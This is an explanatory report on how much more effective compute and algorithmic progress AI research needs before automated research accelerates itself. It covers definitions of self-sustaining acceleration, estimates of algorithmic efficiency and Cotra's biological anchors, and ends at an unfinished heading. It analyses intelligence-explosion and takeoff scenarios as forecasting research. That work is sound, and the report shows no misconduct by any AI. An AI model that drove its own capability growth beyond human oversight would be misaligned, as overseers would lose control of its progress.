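# How much more compute and algorithmic progress is needed before automated AI research accelerates itself

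## The question and the four thresholds it can refer to

AI research includes writing code, running experiments, preparing training data and deciding what to try next, and AI systems now do a growing part of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showing that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If AI speeds up AI research, and that research yields better AI, progress could at some point start to accelerate itself. The question is how much more computing power, or how much improvement in methods, that would take.

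Forecasters tend to answer in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. One OOM is a factor of ten, so three OOMs are a factor of 1,000. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so it triples when a better method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), an early formal model of how automated AI research accelerates itself, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten FLOP with 2020 software. A developer that uses 100 times as many operations, and uses them ten times as efficiently, has increased its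 effective compute by three OOMs.

A forecast in years would combine how much better AI has to become with how fast developers get there. That speed depends on budgets, the supply of chips, and the loop itself, because AI that helps with research changes the pace of further progress. If spending on chips halved, the forecast date would be later, even though the required improvement would be the same. Counting in OOMs avoids this problem, but it assumes that more compute and better algorithms can substitute for each other, and it leaves out data, a limitation that Davidson acknowledges.

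### How the loop works

A new model that can take over some research tasks adds to research effort, the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments. With more research effort, developers find better algorithms sooner. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of the next training run even if the developer adds no chips, so the next model is more capable and can take over more of the research or do the same tasks better.

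Chan and colleagues point out that feedback of this kind is not new, since better computer chips already run better chip-design tools. They suggest that AI may differ in how much it contributes. As AI systems replace human labour on more tasks, each software improvement speeds up a larger part of the next round. The software loop is also fast, because a developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. In slower loops, better AI attracts investment or helps engineers design cheaper hardware.

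The feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research can weaken at any step. Research may hit diminishing returns, compute or data may run short, and some tasks may be hard to automate. A long training run also takes months, no matter how many researchers a laboratory has.

### Partial and full automation

People who ask how far away all this is may have any of four events in mind, and the four need not arrive together.

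The lowest threshold, from which Davidson starts measuring, is AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could make the necessary adjustments within a year if they prioritised it. They don't have to have done so, which means an economy of slow-moving firms can pass this threshold without looking any different. Davidson concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the effects might already be transformative. He values the work at roughly $10 trillion a year, since about half of the world's $100 trillion output pays for human labour.

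If a new model can perform 20% of all tasks, but the world's chips can run only enough copies to replace 1% of workers, then in Davidson's terms AI can perform those tasks but cannot yet automate them. The choice of tasks also matters, because his model makes AI research somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. AI might already handle something like 40% of research tasks when it reaches 20% of tasks overall.

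Full automation of AI research means that AI systems can do every task in AI research and development at least as well as human researchers and at no greater cost. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a similar definition but caution that a laboratory might keep its human researchers anyway, because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.

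In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra speaks of full automation if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Her threshold of adequacy is lower: losing the humans would cut progress by less than 100%, though it might still cut it by 95%. At parity, losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the humans, who may still be better at important parts of the job. At supremacy, humans only get in the way, as they now do for chess computers. In April 2026 she expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Two people who agree with her forecast could therefore give dates about three years apart because they mean different things by "automated".

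### Acceleration in research and in the economy

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Full automation does not guarantee it. For example, suppose a fully automated laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets it run twice as many AI researchers. If ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, progress slows down: when the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 18 and the one after that 27. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much research, progress speeds up, and the next two doublings take nine months and just under seven. The dividing line in this example is a factor of two, and much of the empirical dispute is about which side of the line AI research falls on.

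Suppose AI assistance has doubled everyone's output in a laboratory. If later assistants add nothing more, the laboratory continues at twice its old pace but no longer accelerates. A laboratory can also speed up by continuing to hire people and buy chips, but this does not count as research accelerating itself either, because the outside inputs are growing.

Cunningham and colleagues hold human labour fixed rather than setting it to zero, so acceleration could begin while people still do part of the research. The acceleration also need not last. They think "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips already reaches 50% of what the hardware allows, AI can improve it by a factor of two at most, and further gains must come from elsewhere.

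Explosive growth concerns the whole economy, and its definitions vary considerably. Cunningham (2026) collected them in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The economist William Nordhaus set the threshold at 20% growth a year, and Davidson (2021) set it at more than 30%. In mathematical models, the term usually means that the growth rate keeps rising, sometimes so steeply that output becomes infinite in finite time. By that definition, constant growth of 35% a year would not be explosive, though it would meet both numerical definitions.

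AI research could accelerate without the economy doing so. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at work whose results are easy to verify, such as optimising code or doing mathematics, and much more slowly at messier jobs. Economic growth could also accelerate even if the software loop could not sustain acceleration alone. Better AI raises output, the extra output pays for more chips and data, and these yield better AI. If this economic loop is strong enough, growth can accelerate.

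### From Good's argument to models of compute

The statistician I. J. Good described this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

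Good's argument passes directly from full automation to runaway acceleration, a step that Cunningham and colleagues dispute. A machine may well be able to design a better one, but each improvement could still be harder than the last or depend on some input that the machine cannot speed up. Good therefore needed a premise about returns. The philosopher David Chalmers stated one in *The Singularity* (2010), the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), wrote of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional cognitive ability comes from using existing ability to improve cognition. This makes the premise a matter of degree, which one can at least try to measure.

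In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used existing economic models of research, in which ideas get harder to find, to derive conditions under which automation makes growth accelerate. In 2023, Davidson tied the degree of automation to effective compute. This let him measure the distance to a given level of automation in effective compute, and simulate how AI's help with research changes the speed at which developers cover that distance.

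### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

Much of the public discussion uses the term "recursive self-improvement", which has no settled meaning. A note from METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, accompanied the economics paper and sorted the current uses. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to model improvements. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Clark has also described a more "prosaic" version, in which the productivity of AI laboratories merely compounds.

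Because of this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues do not define the term technically. They define four other terms, and each of the three uses above corresponds fairly closely to one of them.

| Term in Cunningham and colleagues | Definition | Nearest use of "recursive self-improvement" |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | What a system puts out today returns to it as an input tomorrow | Any feedback at all |
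| R&D automatability | AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost | A system that builds its own successor |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to speed up progress in capabilities without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs | Feedback that makes growth faster than exponential |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time | None of the three |

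A company whose AI agents write most of its code under human direction, without self-sustaining acceleration, is already improving itself recursively in Karpathy's sense, but not in the other two. "Intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous, though less so. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a dramatic but finite acceleration in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less.

### From OOMs to years

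Dividing a distance by a speed gives a time. Davidson's best guess for the distance between AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them is 4 OOMs, though he finds anything from about 1 to about 8 plausible. For the speed, a slide presentation of the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, has effective compute growing by 1.3 OOMs a year during the crossing: 0.3 from higher spending, 0.2 from cheaper compute and 0.8 from better algorithms. That is a factor of about 20 every year. The crossing then takes

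4 OOMs ÷ 1.3 OOMs a year ≈ 3 years.

These three years start when AI reaches the 20% mark, which is not necessarily today. At the same speed, Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs would take about nine months to six years.

The speed estimate deserves as much suspicion as the distance estimate. The 0.8 OOMs a year for algorithms is double the rate that the presentation gives for the preceding decade. The increase comes from expected help from AI, so the estimate already includes part of the feedback loop. At that decade's overall pace of about 1 OOM a year, covering the 4 OOMs would take four years. Davidson's report also includes a simple calculation in which AI gives no help with research and the limited supply of chips eventually constrains spending. The average speed is then about 0.5 OOMs a year, and the same distance takes eight years.

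A constant speed is a simplification. If developers cover the first two OOMs at 1 OOM a year, and AI then raises their speed to 2 OOMs a year, all four OOMs again take three years. But the first half takes two of those years, so anyone extrapolating from it would expect the second half to take two years instead of one.

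## Counting compute and algorithms in one unit

Write T for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. Effective compute is then

E = A × T.

Because the two factors multiply, their OOMs add. A is 1 in the base year by definition, and choosing a different base year changes the level of E but not its growth.

A is easy to understand at a single fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much compute a developer needs to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A at GPT-2's level rose from 1 to 700. This is 2.8 OOMs in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. There is no such simple measurement for the frontier, because nobody has trained a model of 2026 quality with 2019 methods to see how much compute that would take.

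### Algorithmic efficiency as a residual

Researchers instead infer A from the progress that compute doesn't explain. Economists estimate productivity growth in a similar way. They work out how much output should have grown given the extra labour and capital, and attribute the remaining growth to productivity. For AI, researchers calculate the expected growth from a scaling law, an equation that relates performance to training compute for models built with the same methods. If a new model performs better than the scaling law predicts for its compute, they count the difference as algorithmic progress. That difference also includes everything else the equation leaves out, including better training data and errors in the compute figures.

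Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for recent models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they first needed a measure of performance that lasts longer than a single benchmark. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, on one common scale. A model's predicted score depends on the difference between the two numbers, and is 50% when they are equal. On this scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, in different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

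The scaling law they fit to these capabilities is

capability = k × ln(T) + b,

where k is what compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of models by Meta, called LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Within each family Meta used the same algorithms and data at several sizes, so the differences between its members should come from compute alone. A comparison across the whole industry would be much less clean, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The average k is 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore raises capability by 0.168 × 2.3, or about 0.39. By this measure GPT-5 is 2.7 OOMs of effective compute ahead of GPT-4.

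With k in hand, they subtracted the contribution of compute from each frontier model's capability. The remainder, b, rose by 0.297 a year. To turn this into a compute saving, one asks how much extra compute would have raised capability by the same amount:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

A year of better methods raised frontier capability about as much as a sixfold increase in training compute would have. Capability rose by about 0.55 a year in total. Better methods account for about 0.30 of that, and the remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing roughly 4.5-fold a year.

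The main weakness of this estimate is that it depends heavily on k. With the LLaMA 2 family alone, k is 0.20 and the yearly gain from algorithms is fourfold. With LLaMA 3.1, k is 0.12 and the gain is twentyfold, because a lower k attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year, where a factor of 1 would mean no algorithmic progress.

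### Estimates of the yearly gain

The best-known estimate is older and lower. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well each predicts standard collections of text. Their equation for the prediction error, or loss, is in its simplest form

loss = p ÷ (N × e^(gt))^α + q ÷ (D × e^(ht))^β.

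N is the number of model parameters, D is the amount of training data and t is the year. A larger model or more data lowers the loss, and the exponential terms treat each parameter and each word of data as becoming more useful by a constant percentage every year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate g + h. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which people usually round to three.

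This result extends only to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, the later phase in which developers turn the text predictor into an assistant or teach it to reason through problems. The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

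Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated algorithmic progress with post-training included. They measured performance by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. Using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, they estimated that 1% more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%, an elasticity of 0.45. In round numbers, a horizon that doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, grows 3.3-fold a year, which at that elasticity requires about 14 times more effective compute each year. If training compute supplied a factor of about four, algorithms must have supplied about 3.5, the figure they report. Their 95% interval is again very wide, from about 2 to 37 times a year, and the elasticity comes from only two model families.

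In February 2026 Anson Ho, first author on both papers by Ho and colleagues, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that algorithmic progress across all training, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. He presents this as a subjective judgement that could change from day to day. The error bars on the published pretraining estimates he collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and there is too little public data on post-training compute to fit any trend to it. He is persuaded that progress is several-fold a year because different methods agree on that much. He also cites OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies a gain of twofold to fivefold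 a year.

Agreement between estimates of algorithmic progress can mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that nearly coincide: the eight-month halving time, about four times a year from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and about three times a year from another paper. Amodei's figure is a guess. The other paper's figure comes from the prices of open models, adjusted for the fall in hardware prices, and may not match the fall in the compute needed for training.

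The highest figures measure something different, namely how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates this by fitting a line through the 2023 to 2025 models that were the most compute-efficient of their time. The slope implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including gains from post-training.

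Catching up to an existing model is easier than building the first one, because a later developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", a technique called distillation. Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute. That apparent thirty- or fortyfold gain leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A developer trying to go beyond the best existing model has no stronger teacher to copy, so Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their 2025 calculation. Even without those models, their result rises from six to about nine times a year if they follow the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

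Lines of this kind also rest on few models, and Anson Ho found some that imply absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year. Several of the compute figures are outsiders' estimates for proprietary models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that capability levels without the doubtful models still give steep slopes, equivalent to 16 to 26 times a year. Developers may also tune newer models to the benchmarks, which is a harder problem to remove and would mean that part of the measured gain does not carry over to other work. The catch-up rate is the wrong number for forecasting when the frontier reaches automated research, though it matters for how soon others can follow.

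### Adding the growth of training compute

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs a year, according to data that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The table converts each estimate of the algorithmic gain into OOMs and adds 0.65 OOMs a year for compute, which corresponds to growth of 4.5 times a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year (range) | OOMs a year from algorithms | OOMs a year with compute |
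|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.8–5.3×) | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Whole training process, through the time horizon | 3.5× (2–37×) | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6× (1–50×) | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training compute, by judgement | 10× (2–50×) | 1.0 | 1.65 |
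| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 1.2–1.8 | Not comparable |

Davidson's figure of 1.3 OOMs a year, from his presentation of the compute-centric framework, is within the range of the first four sums. His best-guess distance of 4 OOMs would take a little over three and a half years at 1.1 OOMs a year and about two and a half years at 1.65.

The compute part of these calculations has also become less certain. Data on the training compute of models since 2024 are scarce, and Anson Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Compute spending has kept rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* has it growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in 2023. But companies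 can spend this money on serving customers or on experiments as well as on larger training runs. How long the growth can last depends on chips, power and money.

A faster estimate of algorithmic progress does not necessarily mean that milestones are closer, because the same slope, k, determines both the estimated speed and how much capability one OOM of effective compute adds. With the k of the LLaMA 2 family, one OOM raises capability by 0.46, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 2.3 OOMs. With the k of LLaMA 3.1, one OOM raises capability by only 0.28, and the same step was 3.8 OOMs. Effective compute grows much faster under the second slope, but the step took the same number of months either way. A forecaster who measures the distance with one slope and the speed with the other will get the time to a milestone wrong by a factor of more than 1.5.

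On the ECI, Cunningham and colleagues find a slope of about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. One OOM is 2.3 such units, so

6.5 × 2.3 ≈ 15 points per OOM.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, which corresponds to about 17% more effective compute. It scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which corresponds to slightly more than one order of magnitude.

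The conversion applies a slope measured on training compute to algorithms as well, which is valid only if capability depends only on the product A × T. The slope also comes from a regression across models. Unless that regression fully separates the effect of compute from that of release date, the slope includes some of the gains from better methods. The true slope would then be lower than 15 points per OOM, and the same 16 points would represent more than one OOM. The conversion also matters because the same slope is used to test whether the research loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

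### Gains that grow with scale

So far, this report has treated an OOM of algorithmic progress as a substitute for an OOM of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests that assumption. Earlier work by Ho and colleagues implied that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's group at MIT tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models with modern methods, then removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlap. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold total gain over an older design, but applying them together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

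The LSTM is a type of network that was common before 2017, when the Transformer, the architecture of current language models, appeared. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage was larger at better levels of performance. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Refinements to the Transformer since 2017, however, gave about the same gain at every size the researchers tested.

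They identify a second gain that depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published an influential scaling law, on the basis of which they advised developers to put relatively more of their extra compute into larger models and less into extra data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which is now called the Chinchilla rule after their model. Following the old advice wastes little compute in a small training run and more in a large one, so the gain from correcting it grows with the compute budget.

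Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the change from LSTMs to early Transformers is worth a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and the improvements that do not depend on scale about 2.6. Together they multiply to roughly 3,360, or 2.1 times a year over the 11 years. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, measured in OOMs. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, the total over the same period could be only about 20. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as 2.5 times a year at the frontier and 1.5 times a year at small scale, or 0.4 and less than 0.2 OOMs a year.

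If this is right, some of what looks like steady invention is a few old inventions becoming more useful as compute budgets grow. If developers kept using the same Transformer design with growing compute budgets, its algorithmic efficiency would rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay flat relative to an ordinary Transformer. The 63% arises only because compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with it. This implies that the advantage slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer who stopped buying chips would therefore lose this part of algorithmic progress as well as the extra compute.

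In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues take the idea to its extreme with the equation

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capabilities and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose A is 1,000 and T is 10, in arbitrary units. Capabilities are then 10 × 10 = 100. If researchers make the algorithms ten times better, A is 10,000 but capabilities stay at 100, because there is too little compute to make use of them. If the developer instead buys ten times the compute, capabilities rise to 100 × 100 = 10,000. Under the usual equation, C = A × T, either step would have raised capabilities tenfold. An analyst who applied the usual equation to this world, and calculated A as C ÷ T, would get 10 before the purchase of chips and 100 after it. The analyst would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms when nobody had invented anything.

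Nobody believes the world is quite like this, but the example shows where effective compute is least reliable as a unit. As long as compute and algorithms grow together in roughly the historical mix, it may not matter much how we divide the credit between them. It matters a lot for self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed stock of chips, because algorithms then have to deliver all the OOMs alone. Historical rates of algorithmic progress could be far too optimistic as a forecast for that case.

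The same appendix also gives a counterargument. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have large budgets. They had little reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed budget, but AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might do so. Academic laboratories, which have little compute, already do this to some extent. If so, the historical bias towards large scale reflects developers' incentives, and research could change direction. I. J. Good's intelligent machine would have to search for a different kind of algorithm, but a fixed supply of chips would not necessarily stop its progress. There is little evidence yet on how well that search would go.

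Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach's results "show conclusively" that the usual equation is wrong. That claim seems too strong for the size of the effect at the frontier. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the conclusion about 2023 requires extending the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach's team warns that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap, and their study leaves out post-training and experiments on data.

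Earlier work had hinted at this problem. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend heavily on the chosen level of performance. Algorithms seem to matter little when the target is easy, because extra compute soon brings the old methods up to it, but they seem to explain almost everything when the target is so hard that the old methods may never reach it with any realistic amount of compute. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their 2024 equation in which the effect of scale differs or changes over time. These fitted nearly as well as the one they chose, so they could not clearly distinguish the two kinds of progress with their data.

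### Progress in data

Another reason to doubt that A measures algorithms is that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, look fairly similar in design. Progress of ten times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Anson Ho calls this "crazy" if better algorithms alone have to explain it, and thinks most of the gain may come from data.

He takes the case for this from the researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers used to train on barely filtered text from the web. They now filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add large amounts of synthetic text, often aimed at the tasks they want the model to do well. Microsoft's small Phi models are one of Millidge's examples. Spending on data also supports his claim. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue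 of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Better data might also explain why capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms.

However, some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. A large comparison of web datasets, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found a tenfold efficiency gain for one new dataset, but most of the older ones were within a factor of three of each other. If the total efficiency gain is in the thousands, differences of this size leave much of it unexplained.

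The distinction between better methods and better data matters when counting OOMs because they require different inputs. A better optimisation method may need only an idea and some experiments. Better data may need human experts or a stronger model to write the examples, and T doesn't include the compute used by that stronger model. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that developers can gain from filtering web text only once. They are more hopeful about post-training data, such as simulated tasks for models to practise on, because AI systems could help build them.

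## Estimates from what it would take to train human-level AI

The oldest way to estimate how much more compute is needed is to calculate the training compute an AI would need to do all human cognitive work, then subtract the amount developers already use. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based early forecasts of this kind on the number of operations a human brain performs each second. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040.

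The speed of a brain indicates how powerful a computer has to be to run a human-level AI. Training one takes far more computation, because the model first has to learn from a great deal of experience. Since 2020, researchers have therefore tried to estimate the compute needed for training. Their estimates assume the algorithms of a fixed year, usually 2020, and count all later algorithmic improvements as gains in effective compute. The estimates are for AI that can do practically all cognitive work, or at least enough of it to transform the economy. Full automation of AI research could come somewhat earlier.

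### Biological anchors

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, which she pictured as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster. She made six estimates, each based on a quantity from biology, and gave each a weight.

Four of the six use the same formula:

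training compute = F × H × N.

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, H is the number of seconds of experience in one training example, and N is the number of examples.

For F, Cotra starts from the human brain, which she puts at about 10^15 FLOP per second. She adds one OOM because human designs are probably less efficient than natural ones, which gives 10^16. If the model performs about 30 operations per parameter per second, in line with the networks of the time, it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than a brain has synapses. N grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, P. In a worked example, Cotra uses N = 1,700 × P^0.8, which gives about 6.5 × 10^14 examples for a model of this size.

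H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the hard term to estimate. It is roughly how much experience a model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, so H is about a second. A model learning to run a research project might get useful feedback only after months. Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible, a range of about eight OOMs. Because H multiplies everything else, this uncertainty carries over in full to the final estimate.

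If H is one year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the product is

10^16 × (3 × 10^7) × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP.

This is close to the median of 10^38 that Cotra gets by combining full probability distributions. (For shorter horizons the simple product overshoots her medians, by a factor of up to about 20.)

Cotra's case for long horizons starts with how inefficiently neural networks learn. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person for virtually any job that involves language. Transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and Cotra doubted that researchers could write a training algorithm that good. She thought it more likely that training would have to find a model that is itself a good learner. Evolution produced such learners through selection over generations that lasted months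 or years, so the training examples might have to be similarly long.

There are also reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can judge many actions long before the consequences arrive, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model might separately learn the short steps of reasoning that make up long decisions, and what it learns on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might make up most of the training. She thought differing intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement over when transformative AI would arrive.

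The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain performs during one human upbringing, rather than on the formula. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 operations. Cotra added three OOMs, mainly because existing models need much more data than people do. She gave this anchor little weight because, if it were right, a company could quite possibly have already trained transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. For the same reason, she ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those up to 10^27, which raised the anchor's median to 10^28.

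The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, typically with nervous systems like a nematode worm's. The total is 10^41 FLOP. For the genome anchor, she uses the formula again with the compute needed to run a brain-sized model, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes, a much smaller space than all possible large brains.

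| Hypothesis | Main assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human upbringing, plus 3 OOMs | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Few parameters, examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
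| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of hours to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution needed | – | 10% |

The combined distribution has a median of roughly 10^35 FLOP, but the medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. Cotra acknowledged that the weights depend on intuitions that vary between people.

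### Twelve more orders of magnitude

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) challenges Cotra's distribution with a thought experiment about what engineers could build with a given amount of compute. Readers may have a view on this even if they have none about genomes or nematodes. In the thought experiment, computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, and researchers have until the end of 2020 to use them. GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP in reality, becomes a 10^35 FLOP project. The chance that someone builds transformative AI is then roughly the chance that it requires no more than 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is about 50% under Cotra's distribution.

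Kokotajlo's answer was 90%, and he would have said 99% if he had not allowed for unknowns and other people's judgement. He sketched five projects that would fit the budget, and could not think of a remotely plausible way for all five to fail. One is a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on a library of 30,000 video games and the text of the internet. Another is a language model with 10^17 parameters that splits large jobs into smaller ones and passes them to copies of itself. The other three are a simulated evolution of intelligent creatures, automated engineering with very detailed simulations, and a search through simulated brains modelled loosely on a scan of a real one.

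These projects are not fully independent. The first two both assume that neural networks keep improving predictably over many more orders of magnitude, and all of them could fail if general intelligence requires some kind of training that none provides. The simulated evolution would also have to be about a million times more efficient than Cotra estimates real evolution was. Still, the thought experiment fairly challenges anyone who gives 10^35 FLOP a 50% chance of being enough without considering what could be done with it. Kokotajlo estimated that raising that probability from 50% to 80% would make Cotra's median date about ten years earlier.

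The argument concerns only how much compute is needed. It doesn't require anyone to obtain 12 more OOMs soon, as Kokotajlo explained in reply to *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. How quickly developers approach that requirement is a separate forecast.

### An upper bound from scaling laws

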